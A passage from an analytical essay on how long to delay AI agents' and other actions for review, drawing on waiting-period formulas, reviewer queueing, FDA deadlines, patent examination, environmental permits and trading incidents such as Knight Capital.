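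If *pLr* is no larger than *c*, waiting costs more than it saves from the start, and the best wait is zero.

At the payment company, 1 per cent of the agent's changes are harmful. Suppose a harmful change costs $100,000, people find faults at a rate of 0.5 an hour, so finding one takes two hours on average, and delaying a change costs $50 an hour. Then *pLr* is $500 an hour, ten times *c*, and the best wait is 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6 hours. In that time people find 90 per cent of the harmful changes. The wait prevents an expected loss of $900 per change and costs $230, so the net benefit is about $670.

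If faults take 25 hours to find on average, *r* is 0.04 and *pLr* is only $40, so the company should not wait. A 48-hour wait would still catch about 85 per cent of the harmful changes, but would cost $2,400 per change to prevent an expected loss of about $850.

As faults take longer to find, the best waiting period first grows and then shrinks to zero. With the other figures unchanged, the company should wait 3 hours if faults take an average of one hour to find. The best wait peaks at about 7.4 hours, when faults also take about 7.4 hours to find, and falls to zero when they take 20 hours.

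Long waits make sense when they cost little. Keeping a storage volume for a few days after a customer asks to delete it might cost ten cents an hour. At that price, even a detection rate of 0.04 justifies a wait of about 150 hours, or six days. The same wait would be far too long for a payment that a supplier needs today.

The loss *L* is the damage that remains after people have repaired what they can, so it is small for actions that are easy to undo. The table keeps *p* at 1 per cent, *r* at 0.5 and *c* at $50.

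| Loss from a harmful change | Best wait | Harmful changes caught | Net benefit per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | none | none | $0 |
| $20,000 | 1.4 hours | 50% | $31 |
| $100,000 | 4.6 hours | 90% | $670 |
| $1 million | 9.2 hours | 99% | $9,440 |
| $10 million | 13.8 hours | 99.9% | $99,200 |

No wait is worthwhile if the loss is $10,000 or less. A company whose backups let it repair a bad change for $5,000 can let such changes through immediately. At the high end of the table, multiplying the loss by ten adds only 4.6 hours to the best wait. Even very dangerous actions therefore don't need waits of weeks if people find faults quickly.

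These figures assume that someone would eventually find every fault. If half the harmful changes contain faults that nobody would notice, the best wait falls to 3.2 hours and the net benefit to about $240. Faults that every reviewer would miss limit the value of waiting, just as they limit the value of extra signatures.

### When to stop testing software

Software engineers arrived at the same formula when they asked how long to test a program before releasing it. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit Kazu Okumoto and Amrit Goel with the first answer based on costs and benefits. Suppose a program contains *a* faults on average and testers find each of them at a rate *b*. Fixing a fault costs *c*₁ during testing and *c*₂ after release, and testing costs *c*₃ per day. Testing should stop after

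(1/*b*) ln(*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*c*₃)

days, or never start if *ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁) is no larger than *c*₃. This is how Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, give the rule, apart from a cap at the end of the software's life. The number of faults replaces the probability of harm, and the saving from an early repair replaces the loss.

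Huang and Lyu cite earlier work which found that repairing a software fault usually costs about ten times as much after release as before. Suppose a program has 100 faults, and testers find 5 per cent of the remaining faults each day. If a repair costs $500 during testing and $5,000 after release, and testing costs $2,000 a day, the best time to stop is after 48 days, with about nine faults still in the program. Finding those faults before release would cost more than repairing them later.

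The number of faults left at that point doesn't depend on how many there were at the start. Similarly, under the payment company's rule, the chance that a change is harmful and nobody has noticed by the end of the best wait is *c*/(*rL*), or 1 in 1,000, whatever *p* was. If 5 per cent of changes were harmful instead of 1 per cent, the company should wait 7.8 hours instead of 4.6 to reach the same risk.

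Both models assume a constant detection rate. Awasthi and Chaudhary note that another engineer, Ohba, observed an S-shaped curve instead, with few discoveries at first, because some faults depend on others. Detection during a waiting period may also start slowly, in which case a very short wait can be worse than none. Suppose someone at the payment company must first open a notice and then work out what is wrong, and each step takes an hour on average. Finding a fault still takes two hours on average, but a five-minute wait loses about $1 per change, while the simple formula predicts a gain of $37.

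### Keeping options open

Economists have a more general account of why waiting can be worthwhile before doing something irreversible. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development can't be undone, so only preserving the land leaves both options open next year. If people will know more by then about what the land is worth in its natural state, preserving it now has extra value because they can use that knowledge when they decide. Arrow and Fisher called this *quasi-option value*. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to business investment.

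*Option value an introductory guide* gives the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building the factory now has an expected value of $600, so it is worthwhile by a standard calculation. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth more, about $773 today, because the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money. If the firm would not learn the new price by waiting, the delay would reduce the investment's expected value from $600 to about $545.

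In general, the option value is the expected value of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, minus the value of the best choice the firm could make now on averages alone. It can't be negative, because a firm that learns more can always make the choice it would have made anyway. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the environmental and business versions are formally equivalent. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* reports a later proof by Christian Traeger that they are distinct but related. The dispute hardly matters for waiting periods, since neither version gives a reason to wait if waiting brings no information.

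Waiting can be the wrong choice even when its option value is positive. Irreversibility counts against an action, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The economist Myrick Freeman objected that option value could be negative when developing land immediately was the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused option value with the total advantage of preserving the land, which can be negative.

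Freeman's other objection, which is more important for design, is that people sometimes learn only by acting. Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that learning by acting strengthens the case for some development, and gave the example of oil companies that drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. They thought such cases were less common in environmental decisions, where scientists can usually study a forest without cutting it down.

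When an AI agent requests a deletion, the waiting period may often pass without anyone noticing the request. If a request to delete PocketOS's storage volume had sat in a queue for 48 hours while the database kept running, Crane would not have known about it unless he received a message. If the host instead takes the volume offline at once and erases it two days later, the customer sees the effect while it is still reversible. Customers are much more likely to notice a mistaken deletion under the second design, but the mistake causes an outage. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) draws a similar distinction for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company that simply waits learns how the technology improves, but only a limited trial teaches it how the technology works in its own organisation.

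People also forget that waiting is possible. Livermore (2013) argues in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue* that American decisions about offshore oil drilling often look like a choice between now and never, so officials do not properly count the value of waiting. An approval screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" leaves out the option to wait in the same way.

### The timing of laws

*Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, by Fagan and Khan, summarises a 2004 model by Parisi, Fon and Ghei that applies option value to legislation. In the model, lawmakers have more reason to delay a law when they cannot recover the resources used to make it, the future is becoming more certain, the law's value is rising over time, and its early benefits are small. All four conditions can hold for a new tax system, while an emergency loan to a failing bank may meet only the first.

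Delay can also change what people propose. *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Gersen and Posner, 2007) argues that rules about timing reduce agency problems, in which people acting for others serve themselves instead. For example, the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election, so a member who votes for a pay rise might lose her seat before receiving it. The formula for the best wait leaves out this effect because it treats *p* as fixed. If a delay discourages people from attempting harmful actions, it is worth more than the formula implies, even when nobody finds a fault. Delay doesn't discourage an AI agent's honest mistakes, so the effect matters mainly for deliberate misuse.

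Regulators can also allow an activity and correct it later. Bocconi University's *When to Step in* describes Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren's study of this choice. Correction works better when regulators can learn from the results and reversal is easy. It also has a "chilling effect", because firms may abandon useful projects that a regulator could later undo. Firms may respond by making reversal harder, for instance by integrating two platforms soon after a merger. An AI agent can make reversal harder without intending to. If it changes a database and then makes fifty more changes that depend on the first, *L* grows with each one, and undoing them all is much harder than waiting before the first change would have been.

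### When waiting is the dangerous choice

So far we have assumed that each hour of delay does the same harm, but sometimes the harm from doing nothing grows. The OECD uses climate policy as an example. Waiting for better science could avoid spending money on controls that turn out to be unnecessary, but warming continues in the meantime, and some of its damage, like the spending, is irreversible. Both waiting and acting now therefore have option value.

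Suppose the payment company's agent proposes to close a security hole. The repair has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100,000 failure, and people would find the fault at a rate of 0.5 an hour, as before. But attackers are learning about the hole, so the cost of delay starts at $50 an hour and rises by $200 an hour every hour. The best wait is about 70 minutes, the time *T* at which *pLr*e^(−*rT*) equals 50 + 200*T*. Waiting 4.6 hours, the best choice when the cost of delay stayed at $50 an hour, would lose about $1,450 compared with installing the repair immediately. If the attackers were already causing $500 of damage an hour, the company should install it immediately.

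Whether to wait also depends on how unclear the right action is. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, which may do best to hold back its advice until it is clearer whether the pilot should climb or descend. Waiting is worthwhile there if the two manoeuvres are hard to choose between and the other aircraft is still far enough away that a delay adds little risk.

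Fagan and Khan study governments that can act before a crisis whose probability rises over time. A government that acts early may pay for protection against a crisis that never comes, while one that acts late may do so after the crisis has arrived. Citizens also prepare, based on when they expect the government to act. If a town's residents expect a sea wall soon, they have reason to stay and repair their homes, which makes the wall more valuable, but if they expect it too late, they may leave. The best date for the government to act is therefore earlier than it would be if citizens' preparations did not depend on it. The model assumes that the government announces the date in advance and keeps to it, so that people can plan around it.

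### Queues

Delay from an overloaded reviewer has no announced end. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory for the average time a task waits before anyone starts on it:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × *s*.

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up, *s* is the average time per task, and *v* measures how much that time varies. *v* is 0 if every task takes equally long, and may be 1 or more if most are short but a few are very long.

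Suppose a reviewer handles ten cases an hour, the cases arrive at random, and *v* is 1. If nine arrive each hour, ρ is 0.9 and a case waits an average of 54 minutes before a 6-minute review, for a total of an hour. If arrivals rise by a tenth, to 9.9 an hour, the average total rises to 10 hours. At ten or more an hour, the backlog grows without limit. A reviewer who is busy almost all the time is therefore close to falling behind, and a manager who wants quick answers has to accept some idle time.

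The payment company needs at least 11 reviewers working eight-hour days to keep up with its agent, because ten would fall behind by 40 changes a day. If the changes arrive at random during working hours and the 11 share one queue, a change waits about 7 minutes on average for a reviewer. If each reviewer has a separate queue, the average wait is about an hour and a half, because some reviewers sit idle while others are overloaded. A twelfth reviewer cuts the wait in the shared queue to less than 2 minutes. If people can review attentively for only six hours a day, the company needs at least 14 reviewers. If every change needs two approvals, it needs at least 21 working eight-hour days.

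Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the agent's output keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) calculates that when the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Growth can also be sudden. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

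*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When a reviewer's load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Slowing down helps if the agent has to wait for an answer before making its next request, because it then makes fewer requests. If it can keep submitting requests, the delay only lengthens the queue. The framework would also let an automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions. If 800 of the company's 1,000 daily changes were of that kind, three reviewers could handle the remaining 200.

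An overloaded system may also save time by checking less. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a model that refers uncertain cases to people. When they are busy, its permitted error rate rises so that it refers fewer cases. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a rational reviewer would do something similar. They derive the same formula as for the best wait, but apply it to the hours a reviewer should spend checking one AI draft. The penalty for each hour depends on how much other work it delays, so the best checking time falls as the queue grows. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the reviewer goes from ignoring drafts whose chance of error seems to be below 11 per cent to ignoring those below 33 per cent.

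Usually nobody examines a case while it waits in a queue for a reviewer, so the time adds cost without catching harmful changes, unlike a planned waiting period. At $50 an hour, ten hours in a queue costs the company $500, while the planned wait of 4.6 hours costs $230 and catches 90 per cent of the harmful changes. Queue time also depends on how busy the reviewers are, so trivial and dangerous changes wait equally long unless someone sorts them, whereas a planned wait can be made longer for dangerous changes.

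As soon as the agent requests a change, the company can tell the people it would affect. Those people can then look for problems while the reviewer is busy, and the hours in the queue count towards the planned wait.

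## Review time in drug approval, patents and environmental permits

Lawmaking is poor evidence of how often people find problems during a wait, because contested bills take longer anyway. Drug and patent reviews are better evidence, because the time available to reviewers changed for reasons that had little to do with the case in front of them. Environmental permits show what happens when opponents can prolong a review by going to court, though they don't provide a similar test.

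### Drug approvals before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Critics complained more about how slowly it approved drugs than about the ones it rejected. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, drug companies pay fees that the FDA can spend on reviewers, and in return the agency has to review nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments and 12 months, later cut to ten, for the rest. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it missed its targets.

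The deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines existed, the approval rate in the sixth month was low.

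In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, counting how many later needed a severe safety warning or left the market. After FDA staff found mistakes in the data, Carpenter corrected them and added more recent cases. According to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, 15 per cent of the 88 deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent. The corrected percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few of them could change the result considerably.

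The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease treated, the drug's novelty, the year and the company's experience. For drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The standard errors imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

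Even the direction of the link between deadlines and drug safety is disputed. A deadline cannot make a drug more dangerous, but drugs still under review in the last two months before the deadline may differ from those the FDA approves early. Carpenter and his colleagues tried to account for this by matching each drug approved just before its deadline to similar drugs approved at other times. In *Time Enough for Safety*, the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the study omitted obvious differences between the drugs and still contained clear errors. Using their own corrected data and added variables, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

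A later study by other researchers supports Carpenter. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017) summarises the study, which covered all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems emerged about 1.9 times as often among those approved near a deadline, but less than half as often among those reviewed in under 200 days. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a study of 560 drugs in which reviews of more than 400 days were associated with earlier safety actions. As with slow bills, the difficulty of the cases probably explains this, so it doesn't show that reviewers should hurry.

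### The December rush

Comparing approvals by calendar date gets around part of this problem, because a drug does not become harder to review in December. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that US regulators made 15 per cent of their approvals in that month, and regulators in Europe and East Asia 21 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly. No rule required the increase. Approvals also surged in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year in Asian countries but not Western ones. The researchers concluded that regulators were trying to finish pending work before the holidays and the end of the year.

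Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than others for the same disease from the same year. In years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December, the December drugs did even worse. Cohen and his colleagues checked whether these drugs were more novel, and whether companies had timed risky applications to come due at the end of the year, but neither explained the difference.

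Adverse-effect reports are a rough measure of safety, since widely used drugs attract more of them. The American result held after adjusting for the size of each drug's market, but in the strictest comparison it just missed the usual 5 per cent level of significance. The European result was stronger. Together with the deadline studies, these results make it likely that hurried approvals do some harm, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

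A company that promises to answer every AI agent's request within an hour may create a similar rush. It could test this by checking whether its reviewers miss more planted requests in the last ten minutes of that hour.

### What more time could have found

The FDA's reviewers work from clinical trials that the company has already finished. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000 and the trials included 3,000 people, there is only a 26 per cent chance that the trials contain any cases. Reviewing the same files for another six months would not change that chance. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that most easily measured information from FDA reviews did not predict later problems. They concluded that reviewers might have been unable to avoid those problems with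 the data they had.

Reviewers also decide the dose, the warnings on the label and which patients should not take the drug. This work tends to come last. In a 2003 survey, FDA staff and government inspectors worried that deadlines made the agency "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Carpenter and colleagues also found that outside advisory committees examined fewer drugs after the deadlines took effect. The committees may have examined even fewer of the drugs approved just before a deadline, but that result was significant in only one of two models. If the harm comes from hurried labels, a few more weeks at the end would help more than a longer review overall.

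Faster approval also saved lives. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 law and its renewal was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000 years, or 40% of the lowest estimate of the gain. For that upper limit, they attributed every withdrawal of a drug submitted in the period to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

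The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Philipson and colleagues calculated the economic value of earlier sales and converted it into years of life, rather than counting patients who survived. Their maximum loss covers only drugs that left the market, so it would miss a drug that harmed many people but stayed on sale with a badly written label.

Cohen and his colleagues estimated that rushed reviews in the United States and the European Union caused at least 1,400 deaths a year. They multiplied 77 drugs approved in December by 1,200 adverse reports each, took 20 per cent of the total as excess, and counted 7.6 per cent of those excess reports as deaths. A report of a death does not prove that the drug caused it. They said they could not tell whether the rush was harmful overall, because they had no measure of how many patients the drugs helped.

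The two sets of findings are compatible. The law gave the FDA money as well as deadlines, and its drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so the agency could shorten reviews without cutting the work in each one by the same amount. Faster reviews may have been a great benefit overall even if the FDA handled the last weeks before each deadline badly. Cohen and his colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a rush would get one more review before going on sale. This would delay only a small number of drugs, by weeks.

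### Patent examiners who lose time when they are promoted

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited period, and the US Patent and Trademark Office is supposed to grant one only if the invention is new and not obvious. Its examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, according to a summary by the law professors Frakes and Wasserman. The office presumes that an application meets the requirements. As with a waiting period, the default is approval, and an examiner who cannot find and explain a reason to refuse the application in the time available is expected to grant the patent.

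The time a patent examiner gets for each application depends on the examiner's pay grade as well as on the technology. Each promotion cuts that time by 10 to 15 per cent, so examiners at the top grade get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), used this schedule as a *natural experiment*, in which ordinary events change one factor much as an experimenter would.

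Written Description (2014), a blog on patent law, recalls that Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already shown that experienced examiners grant more patents. Strict examiners may have left the office sooner, or people may have become more lenient with age. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through successive promotions, so differences between those who stayed and those who left could not explain the result. Growing experience still could, but it builds up gradually, while review hours drop on the date of a promotion. If an examiner's grant rate jumps at each promotion, the lost hours are the likelier cause.

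After promotions, patent examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents appeared to be weaker than average. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that, across 1.4 million applications, examiners at grade 14, near the top of the pay scale, had a grant rate 29 per cent higher than those at grade 7.

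Promotion to the higher grades cuts examiners' review time and also lets them issue decisions without a colleague's signature, so part of the increase in grants at those grades might come from losing a second reviewer. Promotions at the lower grades cut examiners' time without giving them that authority, so the increase in grants there is hard to attribute to anything except time.

A more serious difficulty is that more grants may not mean more mistakes. An examiner with extra hours will find more reasons to refuse an application, and some of those reasons may be bad. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average. The weakness of the additional patents supports this assumption, but no court has ruled on most of them.

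Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the share of applications granted by 19 percentage points. For 1,000 applications at 19 hours each, the office would spend 19,000 more hours and grant 190 fewer patents, or 100 hours for each additional refusal. If all 190 patents were invalid, the extra time would be worthwhile if the harm from an invalid patent exceeded the value of 100 hours of an examiner's work. If only half were invalid, each correct refusal would take 200 hours, and the office would wrongly refuse one valid application for every invalid one.

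Lemley argued in 2001 that more examination was a poor investment because few patents ever matter commercially, so it would be cheaper to let courts examine those few closely. Frakes and Wasserman later reached the opposite conclusion, estimating that better examination would save more in legal costs than it would add in salaries. The answer also depends on whether the effects of a bad patent can be undone. A court can cancel the patent, but by then competitors may have paid for licences or abandoned a product.

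### Environmental reviews and lawsuits

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. An agency must consider the harm but may still approve the project. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) describes the time limits that Congress introduced in 2023. An environmental assessment, which covers projects whose effects are unclear or not expected to be significant, should take no more than a year. An environmental impact statement, which covers projects with significant effects, should take no more than two years, or three if the project is extraordinarily complex. Agencies deal with routine actions in days or weeks.

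Published figures for how long these reviews take differ widely. In July 2025 the House Committee on Natural Resources (2025), arguing for further reform, said that an impact statement took 4.5 years. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for those completed in 2024, 28 per cent less than in 2020. The committee's figure is an average from older data, and a few very long reviews raise an average much more than a median. Still, only about 41 per cent of the 2024 statements took two years or less, so the new two-year limit is demanding.

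Impact statements make up about 1 per cent of all NEPA reviews, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025). The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. Even if that is true of most projects, review may still be the main cause of delay for a large power line, which is the kind of project likely to need an impact statement.

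After the review, opponents can sue, arguing that the agency's study was inadequate. In *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, the Breakthrough Institute, which wants to make infrastructure easier to build, counted about 39 appeals court cases a year from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won roughly 80 per cent of them, but on average 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal.

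Not all of that time is added delay, because the 4.2 years include the months before anyone sued, and work can continue during a lawsuit unless a court stops it or investors become unwilling to fund it. But a lawsuit can delay a project even when the agency wins. The Surface Transportation Board approved a new 88-mile railway in Utah, intended mainly to carry crude oil, in December 2021. An appeals court overturned the approval in August 2023 because it thought the board should have studied the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled for the board in May 2025, almost three and a half years after the approval.

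According to Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law scholars, the Breakthrough study's reliance on appeals is a fatal weakness. Appeals are an unusual set of cases because the loser at trial decides whether to continue. Suppose challengers win 30 of 100 cases at trial. The agencies redo their studies in most of those 30 cases and appeal only five, while the challengers appeal 35 of their 70 losses. If appeals courts uphold nine out of ten trial rulings, the agencies will win 32 of the 40 appeals, or 80 per cent, compared with 70 per cent of the original cases.

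The Breakthrough Institute's later report, *The Procedural Hangover*, concludes more broadly that most of these lawsuits fail and hardly change the projects. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) objects to the suggestion that a losing case must have been frivolous. A case with a 30 per cent chance of success may be worth bringing. The threat of a lawsuit may also lead agencies to do better studies in cases that never reach court, a benefit that counting verdicts cannot measure. But it may equally lead them to write longer studies that help them in court and do nothing for wildlife. The institute acknowledges that court records are too incomplete to show the full effect.

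### The rules since 2025

In the Utah railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies about what a review should cover. The Council on Environmental Quality had withdrawn its detailed NEPA regulations earlier in 2025. According to *NEPA*, an analysis by the law firm Carlton Fields, challengers had relied on those rules to show that a review was deficient, and non-binding guidance will be much less useful to them.

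So far the results look surprisingly similar to earlier ones. By 6 August 2025, Carlton Fields had found 17 rulings on the merits of NEPA claims since the Supreme Court's decision. Agencies had won 14 of them (82 per cent), but with so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 96 per cent. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) counted 32 substantive appeals court decisions in 2025, and the government won 72 per cent of them outright.

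The win rate may be a poor measure of the ruling's effect. When lawsuits become harder to win, people with weak cases stop bringing them, and agencies may take more risks with their studies. Either response could keep the win rate near its old level even if the ruling had changed a great deal. A fall in new lawsuits would be a clearer sign, but it will take time to appear in the appeals courts, where most of the 2025 cases had begun before the ruling.

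The limits on review time also have weaker penalties than the drug deadlines. When an agency misses one, it must explain why in a report to two congressional committees, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Report to Congress on Missed Deadlines* (2025) collects these explanations for the first two years. The project's sponsor can also ask a court to set a new timetable. Since July 2025, a sponsor has also been able to pay 125 per cent of the expected cost of a review for a shorter limit, which is one year for an impact statement. This resembles the bargain the drug companies made in 1992, but it will work the same way only if the money pays for more reviewers.

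### Who used the time, and who paid for it

The three systems gave the extra time to different people, and imposed its cost on different people.

| | Drugs | Patents | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examined the case | FDA staff and outside advisers | One examiner, often with a senior colleague | Agency staff and the public, then judges |
| What they could find | Poor doses, warnings and labels, but few rare side effects | Earlier inventions already on record | Gaps in the agency's study |
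| Who bore the cost of waiting | Patients who needed the drug | Applicants and the patent office | Builders and future users of the project |
| What happened when time ran out | The FDA risked losing fees | The examiner granted the patent | The project usually kept waiting |

The case for more review time is strongest for patents. The evidence against a bad application usually already exists in an earlier patent or article, and an extra hour goes directly into the examiner's search for it.

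In drug review, the detection rate depends on the kind of fault. Extra weeks of review can improve a drug's label, but most rare side effects will show up only after more patients have taken the drug. For those, it makes more sense to approve the drug and monitor it closely than to keep it off the market while reviewers reread the trials. Even with monitoring, the first patients to have the side effect will suffer it before anyone can issue a warning.

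A lawsuit over a permit adds the most time and probably the least examination per month. Judges look at whether the agency studied the right questions, usually from a record the agency finished before the case began, and do not collect environmental data themselves. If they find a fault, they normally order a better study, which may not change the project. As with impact assessments of laws, there is much better evidence about the studies themselves than about whether decisions improved.

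The people who decide how long a review lasts are often not harmed by the delay. Opponents who sue over a railway pay their lawyers but lose nothing when construction starts late, and may want the delay. The FDA was in a similar position before 1992. If it approved a dangerous drug, the victims and their families could blame it, but patients who died waiting for a good drug rarely knew that earlier approval would have saved them. The deadlines partly reversed that incentive, because a missed deadline was visible immediately, while the harm from a rushed approval took years to emerge and was hard to trace to the rush.

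## Built-in delays in financial markets and software

Stock exchanges and software companies have dealt with programs that act faster than people can follow since long before AI agents existed, and some have added delays on purpose. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) gave this practice its name. Such a system solves a technical problem, such as matching buyers and sellers of shares, in a way that looks wasteful until one considers another value, such as fairness or trust. For example, an iPhone makes its user wait after a wrong passcode, and the wait grows with each mistake. A machine could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 14 minutes at 12 codes a second, but would need more than a year at one an hour.

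A delay can give people time to look for faults, which is the purpose of the waiting periods in drug review and lawmaking. It can also interrupt a feedback loop, in which one program's action sets off another's, or remove the reward for being fastest. People usually need minutes or days to find a fault, but a few seconds may be enough to break a loop between programs, and less than a thousandth of a second can change which one wins a race.

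### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 998.5 points, according to Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash*. US regulators traced the start to the market for E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an investor set an algorithm to sell 75,000 contracts. Its target each minute was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

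High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Those resales counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000 because programs were trading the same contracts back and forth, the algorithm would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even if nobody wanted to hold more contracts.

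| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| Shortly after the pause | Prices steady and begin to rise |
| 2:51 | The algorithm stops selling |

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what was going wrong, but it gave buyers' programs a chance to place new orders before the next sale. Selling pressure then eased and more buyers appeared, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. One case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the recovery wasn't caused by the original seller leaving the market, because its algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling as prices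 rose.

The pause applied only to the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and a few traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60 per cent away from their pre-crash levels.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how this happened.

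In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody else checked the work. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight's engineers had moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and they never retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

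On 1 August, orders that used the switch began arriving before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Over the next 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old function too.

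Knight therefore had an accidental waiting period of 89 minutes, with a description of the fault in its employees' inboxes. The wait was useless because nobody was assigned to read those emails, so the detection rate was practically zero.

An automatic stop would not have required human review. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to the system that sent orders. Its purchases and short sales grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped them almost immediately. Managers saw the account filling up when the market opened, but their screen did not show the limits, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

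### Trading halts in March 2020

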